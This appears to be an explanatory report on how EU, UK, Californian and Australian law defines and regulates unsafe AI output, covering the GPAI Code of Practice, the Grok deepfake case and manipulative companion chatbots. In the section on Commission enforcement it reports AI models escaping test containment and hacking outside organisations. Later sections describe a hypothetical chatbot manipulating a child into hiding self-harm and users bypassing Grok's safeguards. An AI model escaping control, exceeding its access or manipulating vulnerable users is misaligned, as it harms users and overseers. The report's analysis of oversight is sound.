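The provider must include biological risk, which is on the mandatory list. It develops scenarios of how harm could occur, such as a chatbot helping a beginner at each stage where beginners usually give up. It also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as what is already available online and what went wrong in past attempts.

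The provider then evaluates the model. It can use a set of expert questions, or a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. For biology, the participants would work on a harmless substitute. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so the provider also has to bring out and measure the model's full abilities, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. Independent evaluators normally take part, and a provider that uses none has to justify this.

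Next, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm. A simple estimate of the additional attacks per year might be

$$A = N \times u \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who seriously try each year, $u$ is how much the model's full help raises each person's chance of success, and $s$ is the share who get that help despite the safeguards. With invented figures of 50 people and an increase of one percentage point, an unprotected model adds one attack every two years. If safeguards stop 98% of these people from getting help, it adds one every 100 years.

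Real estimates are much less certain, because nobody knows $N$ and a study can measure $u$ only indirectly. The Code therefore also accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate" or "critical". It does not specify whether one additional attack in 100 years would be acceptable.

To decide this, the provider compares the model with the levels of capability, called tiers, that it has defined in its framework. It must include a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or users get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It could filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or give only vetted laboratories access to the full model. The Code encourages precise methods that leave useful biomedical abilities intact, because a vaccine researcher may ask nearly the same question as a would-be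 attacker.

Safeguards also have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which depends partly on how the provider releases the model. Filters on the provider's servers may be enough for a hosted chatbot, but not for a model with published weights.

By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a list of topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The provider writes this list, which is the closest the Code comes to defining unsafe output. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long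 as it submits a shorter version first.

The chatbot should refuse the request. If the user gets an answer on the fiftieth attempt, the provider has not automatically broken the Code, because its duty concerns the risk rather than any individual answer. But the provider must monitor use after release and reassess the model if the user's success suggests that its safeguards are weaker than it thought.

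If a model's answer contributes to a death, the provider must send the AI Office an initial report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one level the model has not reached. Each provider sets its own tiers within these limits and explains why they keep risk acceptable.

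Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. This means help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at this level. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, it also requires safeguards during development.

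"Meaningful" can be measured only by the tests that OpenAI chooses, and another company could reasonably choose stricter or looser ones. The same framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce this and to remain more protective than the competitor. The Code has no such exception and allows a release only if the risk is acceptable, so a signatory that wanted to consider its competitors would have to justify this as part of its criteria.

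There are good reasons to let providers write the criteria. They know their models best, measurement methods are still immature, and a numerical limit set in 2025 could already be out of date. A regulator that wrote the limits would probably also depend on the same few companies for information. The disadvantage is that the company deciding whether a risk is acceptable also earns money from releasing the model.

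In an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This would help catch false or careless reports, but it would not settle disputes over how much risk is too much when both sides accept the test results.

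The Code limits conflicts of interest inside a company. A provider is presumed to comply with the rules on responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, includes a checklist for this part of the Code.

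A shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models is harder to defend, because the model used for comparison may never have gone through the full assessment. A provider can skip some of the work, such as giving outside evaluators access for monitoring after release, if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests than a safe reference model and has no differences that would materially increase the risk. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

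### Risks that moved between drafts

The list of mandatory risks changed while the experts were writing the Code. The first draft, from November 2024, had six: the four in the final version, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft, from March 2025, required providers to assess only those four. It moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for providers to consider, alongside threats to privacy, freedom of expression and children. It also stopped listing automated research separately, but the final Code mentions it as a possible cause of loss of control.

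Supporters of the shorter list could rely on the word "specific" in Article 3(65). Simple software can discriminate too, and whether a model discriminates often depends on how it is used. Bias in recruitment, for instance, is easier to test in the finished tool than in the underlying model. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems will also cover such tools.

Civil society groups and several politicians who had negotiated the Act objected that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council adopted. Their best textual argument is that recital 110 mentions discriminatory content and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights. The definition also counts a model's reach, and a small bias in a model with hundreds of millions of users can affect more people than a large bias in one company's software.

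The Code's final version is a compromise, because providers must at least consider discrimination and the other risks on the longer list. This may not achieve much in practice, since identifying an additional systemic risk creates more work for the provider. But the mandatory list does affect providers' behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, whereas the Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation.

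### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Outlook Business (2025) attributes this to xAI's view that the rules on transparency and copyright are harmful.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that have not signed still have the duties in Article 55 if their models pose systemic risk, but they must show in another way that they comply. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

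### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give access to their models and how they can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

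The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how providers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies.

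Two incidents from the summer soon became the main subject. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both cases concern what models did rather than what they told users, so the rules on illegal content or banned images would not have been much use. The Code's mandatory list, however, includes both loss of control and cyber offence.

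*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews. Experts from the Scientific Panel contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case of a model escaping containment, whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

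In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet fined any provider for breaching Article 55.

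A case could fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that providers of models with systemic risk should have foreseen an escape in their risk assessments. That reply is more convincing if the model was already on the market when it was tested. If it wasn't, the exemption seems to apply directly, and the Commission would have to base its case on the provider's duties for its other models.

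The Commission's resources are also limited. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

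### California's definition in numbers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

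The Californian definition is clearer than the EU's "significant impact", but narrower. A model that helps 60 people commit one poisoning each does not meet it, because no single incident is large enough. An EU provider could treat the same pattern as a systemic risk, since the harm spreads with the model's use. The Californian definition also excludes mass manipulation and discrimination, as well as information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without an AI model. If the chatbot answers the biological request by merely repeating a public textbook, the answer does not count in California, but an EU provider has to consider whether the model makes the information easier to use.

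SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework with thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and, as in the EU, they set the thresholds themselves. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define how bad the outcome must be, but the law sets no maximum probability, so each developer has to decide whether, for example, a 1% chance of such a disaster is acceptable.

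A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published framework, so the state can enforce those commitments even where the law sets no standard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum would be $300 million for a company with annual turnover of $10 billion.

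## Chatbots inside large platforms: the Digital Services Act and the Grok case

The Digital Services Act also imposes duties about systemic risk, but on online services rather than AI models. These duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. X, formerly Twitter, is one of them. Around New Year 2026, its built-in chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The AI Act did not yet ban systems that do this, so the Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act.

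### What Articles 34 and 35 require

Article 34 requires the company to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service and related systems. It must do this at least once a year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public security. It also lists gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

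The company must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. It must also examine how its own choices affect the risk, including choices about moderation, advertising and the recommender system that selects what each user sees.

Under Article 35, the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. For example, it can redesign a feature, test and adapt its algorithms, employ more moderators or label deep fakes. This is a duty of means, so one illegal post does not put the company in breach. The company must also pay particular attention to how its measures affect fundamental rights, so in principle over-blocking counts against a measure.

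Under the AI Act, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas under the Digital Services Act it comes from a service's very large audience, however simple the technology. A mediocre image generator can therefore create a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act if a platform offers it to 100 million people.

The dispute over who provides the content that a chatbot writes matters for the hosting exemption, but not for these duties. Article 34 covers illegal content that spreads through the service, whether a user or a machine wrote it.

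### What Grok produced

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. It has been built into X since 2024. Users can ask it for text, images or background on a post, and can do so in a public reply. Grok answers such requests publicly, so asking for an image also publishes it, often directly below the photograph of the person it depicts.

In September 2025 the Commission had already sent X questions about Grok, including some about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written that summer, according to the Commission's later announcement, which IT-Online reprints.

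In late December 2025, X launched a feature for altering images and videos. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users soon realised Grok would undress people in photographs, and that the resulting images mainly showed women and girls. Some showed women in violent or humiliating scenes. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026) adds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users also had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions.

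### Estimates of the number of images

The best-known estimates come from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group and long-standing critic of X. The Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, about 41% of all the images it posted in that time. The CCDH estimated that it posted about three million sexualised images of women, men and children in eleven days, or 65% of the total. Press reports sometimes merge the two estimates. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, for example, attributes the lower figure to both organisations.

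The CCDH did not look at every image. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million, sorted the sample with the help of an AI tool and scaled up the result. For the overall figure, a sample of this size is easily large enough. The CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. If $k$ is the number of such images found, the sampling error is roughly

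$$\pm 2\sqrt{k} = \pm 20,$$

or about 20%. Chance alone could therefore put the true number anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000, before any errors in sorting.

The definition of "sexualised" affects the figures more than sampling does. The CCDH included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not examine the users' requests, so it could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the original photographs were already revealing. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the legal definition is narrower than the CCDH's, and some images may not meet it. The estimates show an enormous problem, but they do not establish how many images were illegal.

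The Commission gave no figures in its announcement. It referred to content that "may amount to child sexual abuse material" and said the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission was expressing a suspicion that justifies an investigation and had not made an official finding.

### What X changed

X first responded in early January, when its Safety account warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. According to Harrison Dupré, Musk initially laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's user numbers.

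X then limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it and made them easier to identify, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in photographs. In mid-January, X announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. As announced, this restriction is stricter than the EU's later ban, which generally allows bikini pictures.

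The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, the chatbot's separate website. Guides to bypassing the safeguards were also circulating publicly. In its stock market filing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

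### The Commission's investigation

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the platform in the EU. Those risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before introducing functions that would critically change the platform's risks.

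The second issue may be easier to decide because it depends on whether a document existed on a certain date, whereas a company can argue for years about whether a filter was good enough. If X introduced the image-editing feature without assessing it first, the Commission only has to show that a critical impact was likely, without identifying the best possible filter or counting the images.

At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommender system to cover the planned switch to a Grok-based system. The extension concerns which posts people see, not what Grok generates.

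While the proceedings are open, the Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect X's offices. It may order interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes, or accept binding commitments from X and close the case. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is assisting because X's EU headquarters are in Ireland. National regulators cannot pursue the same suspected breaches of the Act themselves.

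The Grok case is still open, and the European Commission has not fined X in it. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 24 July 2026, shows the opening of the investigation but no preliminary findings, in which the Commission would formally set out its objections. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided.

Separately from the Grok case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for changes, which dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reports was a response to that fine.

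X is challenging the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court. The US government has applied to support the challenge, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The lawsuit does not concern Grok, but Vergnolle believes American pressure to enforce the Act less strictly makes the Grok case more important.

### Proceedings elsewhere

The British regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it warned X about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

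French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to an article in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. The European investigation does not require proof of such a motive, since a company can breach Articles 34 and 35 without intending harm.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November 2026. They allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X responded with a long statement about protecting children that was much more serious in tone than Musk's first reaction. Three teenagers from Tennessee have also sued, and one of them alleges that abusers used school photographs of her to make illegal sexual images. The states' legal theory differs from the EU's, because a company that openly described its product as unsafe might avoid misleading consumers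 but would still have to reduce the risk under Article 35.

### Whether X had to assess Grok

Very large platforms publish their annual risk assessments. Vergnolle examined the three that X has produced and found that none mentions Grok as a risk. She argues that this is a breach. After examining the corporate and technical links between Grok and X, she distinguishes three versions of the chatbot and concludes that Grok belonged in the assessments because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

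In its public statement in January, X discussed the users who requested illegal images but did not explain why the assessments leave out Grok. X could argue that a separate company developed Grok and that the chatbot has its own website and app. It could also point out that an annual report completed before late December 2025 could not have assessed a feature that did not yet exist.

The argument about separate companies is weak for the version inside X. Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks from the service and its related systems, and a platform could otherwise avoid this duty by moving each risky feature to a sister company. The argument about timing is better, but it covers only the new feature. X had offered Grok on the platform since 2024, and platforms must assess critical new functions before launch because annual reports can miss them.

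X also had notice that the Commission considered generative AI relevant. In March 2024 the Commission asked X and seven other large services how they were managing its risks, including false answers and viral deepfakes.

The conclusion is less certain for Grok.com. The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions on X, and a picture that someone makes and views on the separate website does not spread through X. If the user posts it on X, the platform must deal with it like any other illegal image. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define clearly what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot decide for themselves which integrated services to leave out.

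She also criticises how X assessed the risks it did include. In its reports, X treats protecting minors mainly as checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. This leaves out children who never use X but appear in other people's photographs. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", yet rates its spread as a "low risk item" because it considers its controls sufficient. Such a rating can be legitimate if a company has tested its controls, but controls on uploaded material are weak evidence that a tool that makes new images is low risk.

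### Chatbots that are not part of a platform

The Digital Services Act covers intermediary services and has no category for chatbots. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 can apply to a stand-alone chatbot only if it counts as an online platform or an online search engine. A platform stores users' content and distributes it to the public, which does not happen in a private conversation. A search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format".

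On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission did so because ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

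According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this group, which had 28 members after the decision. None of the others was a stand-alone chatbot. The designation does not imply wrongdoing by OpenAI, which has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. If a user asks for a hateful leaflet and the model writes it without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the answer does not come from a search engine. The Commission could reply that it designated ChatGPT, not just the search function, and that the model is at least a related system. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, which fits this broader reading but does not settle the question. The broader reading also seems more practical,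 because the same model answers with and without web search, and users may not notice whether it has searched.

OpenAI will then have risk duties under two laws. Recital 118 of the AI Act, which is not binding, is meant to avoid duplication. When a model is part of a designated service, authorities should presume that its provider meets the AI Act's corresponding obligations, unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. One likely example is a developer losing control of its model.

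A chatbot that cannot search the web probably falls outside the definition of a search engine, however many people use it. One that can search the web but has only 30 million EU users is too small for the Digital Services Act's risk assessment duties to apply. An AI feature inside Google Search or Bing is covered by that service's duties. Two companies' chatbots could therefore give the same dangerous answer, but only one company might have to assess the risk under the Digital Services Act. The other could still have duties under the AI Act.

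The size threshold also limits what the Act can do about undressing apps. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or could have enforced existing rules more strictly. Stricter enforcement might have been enough for X, but Shultz and colleagues point out that the Act's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small, often foreign sites. They found 50 members of the European Parliament depicted in or associated with such material, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of eight of the women were online at the time.

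### How the Commission judges a company's measures

Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 sets a threshold for compliance, such as a maximum number of illegal images per million. The Commission's other cases are therefore the best guide to what it expects. Two of them ended in fines in 2026, while the cases against Meta and TikTok have only reached preliminary findings.

The European Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million in May for a poor risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It also failed to examine how its recommendations and its promotion through influencers could spread illegal products. An independent organisation bought products anonymously and tested them for the Commission, and found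 that many chargers and baby toys were unsafe.

In July the Commission fined AliExpress, another online shop, €550 million for failing to properly assess and reduce risk. AliExpress had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings, and had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked (Vimal, 2026, *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods*). The company called the fine disproportionate.

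On 3 December, the European Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not assessing specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, yet the company did not adapt its detection of fake accounts well enough. Users also lacked adequate tools for reporting large numbers of these advertisements.

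The Commission suggested remedies, including checking who is behind an advertisement, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. It expects platforms to detect scams in advance as well as respond to reports. This goes further than removing illegal content once notified, but the Commission did not demand that platforms eliminate every scam.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from November 2026, describes a feed that shows more and more similar videos to someone who watches videos about sadness or body image. The Commission considers TikTok's assessment of this effect and its measures against it inadequate. A company can thus fail to comply with Article 35 even if its moderators remove every illegal post, because the design of its platform can create the risk.

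These findings against Meta and TikTok are preliminary. Both companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission may change its view or accept commitments from them. The companies can also challenge a final decision in court.

If the Commission applied the same criteria to Grok, X would struggle to defend assessments that omit the chatbot, since Temu was fined for one that was merely too general. Staffing could be another weakness. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission could also repeat its approach to Temu by having independent testers send Grok a realistic set of requests and count the forbidden images it produces. It would still have to decide how many failures are compatible with "effective" measures.

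## Lawful content that harms the person who receives it

Some generated text is legal but dangerous for the person who reads it. A chatbot might encourage a user to self-harm, help a girl with anorexia eat even less, or engage in sexual role-play with a child. Julie Inman Grant, head of Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls such material "lawful but awful", according to AAP's *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids*.

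A definition of "safe" based on illegality misses much of this material, because legality mostly depends on the text and the author's intention, while the harm depends on the reader. A nutritionist can read a starvation diet without risk. Some of the worst content is illegal in certain circumstances. Intentionally encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales, for example, but a model has no criminal intent, and its provider normally wants to discourage suicide.

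Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 UK children use AI chatbots, compared with about two-thirds of adults. Some children and adults use them for companionship.

Legislators have other ways to define harmful content. They can keep certain material from a particular audience, usually people under 18. They can regulate a subject, such as suicide, for all readers. Or they can prohibit an effect, such as a change in someone's behaviour that leads to serious harm, whatever the subject. The UK and Australia combine audience and subject, California relies mainly on subject, and the EU's rule depends on the effect.

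### Manipulation and exploitation under the AI Act

Two prohibitions in Article 5(1) of the AI Act have applied since February 2025. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if two conditions are met. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

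Point (b) concerns systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. But an authority doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired the person's decision, which makes point (b) easier to apply to children.

Under the February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the person is. Because likely harm is enough, an authority can act before anyone is harmed.

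According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be prohibited. A chatbot that openly urges a user to see a doctor would not breach the rule, even if it changes the user's mind.

Lawyers disagree about whether the provider must intend the harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm when the system uses purposefully manipulative techniques. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* concludes that neither point requires intent, because both cover a system's effect as well as its objective. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also considers that the ban on manipulation applies without intent to manipulate.

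The wording favours the second view, since the reference to an effect would otherwise add very little. But "purposefully" must also mean something, and a provider whose model picked up flattery or emotional pressure during training could argue that nobody chose the technique. This defence is much weaker when the user is a child, because point (b) does not contain the word "purposefully".

### Which conversations would meet the threshold

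Suppose a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, keeps a lonely fourteen-year-old talking for hours every night. It pleads with him when he wants to leave and advises him to hide his self-harm from his parents. This probably breaches point (b), because the app takes advantage of his age, he stays silent when he might have asked for help, and serious harm is likely. Internal documents showing that the provider tuned the app to prolong conversations would strengthen the case.

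A general chatbot might instead give the same boy a starvation diet because he asked for one. The harm may be just as serious, but the provider could argue that the system only followed his instructions, and so neither exploited his age nor distorted his behaviour. That argument is less convincing if the chatbot had information showing his age and praised him for each kilogram he lost. Still, a rule about distorted behaviour is easier to apply to a system that pushes its users towards harm than to one that follows their instructions.

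Sexual role-play with a child raises a similar question. The psychological harm is easy to foresee, but the authority must also show how the conversation changed the child's behaviour, for example by leading the child to keep secrets or seek out more extreme content.

Adults in a crisis have less protection. A long-term depression may count as a disability, and the guidelines, as quoted by EPR, a European network of disability services, refer to "cognitive and other limitations and weaknesses". Despair after a divorce probably doesn't count, so the user would have to show manipulation under point (a).

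The maximum fine is the same as for the new ban on intimate images. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines make national authorities primarily responsible. But since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has supervised most chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model.

The AI Act does not prescribe a particular safeguard against either practice. A cautious provider would test long conversations as well as single answers, avoid rewarding the model simply for keeping people online, and change how the model responds when a user seems to be a child or in distress.

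### The UK's categories of content harmful to children

The British law is far more specific about subjects. Section 60 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines content harmful to children through two lists and a residual category. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) reproduces the lists:

| Category | Content |
|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, except text-only pornography; content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, deliberate self-injury or an eating disorder |
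| Priority content | Abuse and hatred based on characteristics such as race or disability; bullying; serious violence; dangerous stunts; encouragement to take a harmful substance or a harmful quantity |
| Residual category | Other content presenting "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" |

If children are likely to use a service on which users share content, the service must have proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering primary priority content. It must protect the age groups at risk from the other two categories. Search services have the weaker duty of minimising the risk that children encounter such content. To comply, a provider needs to either know which users are children or keep the material from everyone.

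The exception for text was written with websites in mind, but it matters much more for chatbots because sexual role-play is usually text. A provider might have to treat such role-play as part of the residual category, but only if it first concludes that the risk to children is significant.

The Act also does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. A companion app that talks to each user privately could meet all three conditions. If a user posts the conversation on a social network, the network has to treat it like any other post.

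The British government considers this gap fairly small. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. But the Act may cover a service without covering every answer it gives. For services where users share content, section 60 applies only to user-generated content, and it is debatable whether this includes a private answer from the provider's own model.

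CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government announced it would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chatbots would have to withhold sexual role-play from children. In July the government added plans for mandatory breaks for all users under 18, though experts still have to advise on their length and frequency. It also promised action against chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, including bans on certain services if other measures fail. The government aims to introduce regulations for these plans by July 2027.

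In a consultation that opened on 8 December 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposes extending the Act's duties on illegal content to more chatbots, using a power that Parliament granted in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The department counts content that encourages or assists suicide as illegal, so the change would help with some of the most serious cases. But it would not by itself require a stand-alone chatbot to keep lawful dieting advice from a child.

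Services that publish pornographic images, video or audio must use "highly effective" age checks, a separate duty that Ofcom already enforces. Ofcom is investigating Novi, a companion chatbot company with 100,000 to 300,000 monthly UK users, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The investigation concerns access to pornography and does not cover what the company's characters say about self-harm.

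### Australia's choice between checking age and blocking content

Australia's codes on age-restricted material have applied to chatbots since March 2026. Industry associations drafted them, and the regulator, eSafety, registered them, which makes them enforceable. A company that disobeys a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's fact sheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). The fact sheet also lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material among eSafety's first priorities for 2026.

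eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines the material that generative AI services must deal with: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. Self-harm material is content that "encourages, promotes or provides instruction for" suicide, deliberate self-injury, or an eating disorder and associated behaviour. This is close to the British wording, but "material" includes text in every category, so the Australian rules can apply to sexual role-play that is only written.

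The content must also belong to a class that Australia's film and publication ratings would normally restrict to adults. Providers can develop their own process based on the ratings board's criteria instead of sending each answer to the board. A disagreement with eSafety over one item does not by itself prove a breach.

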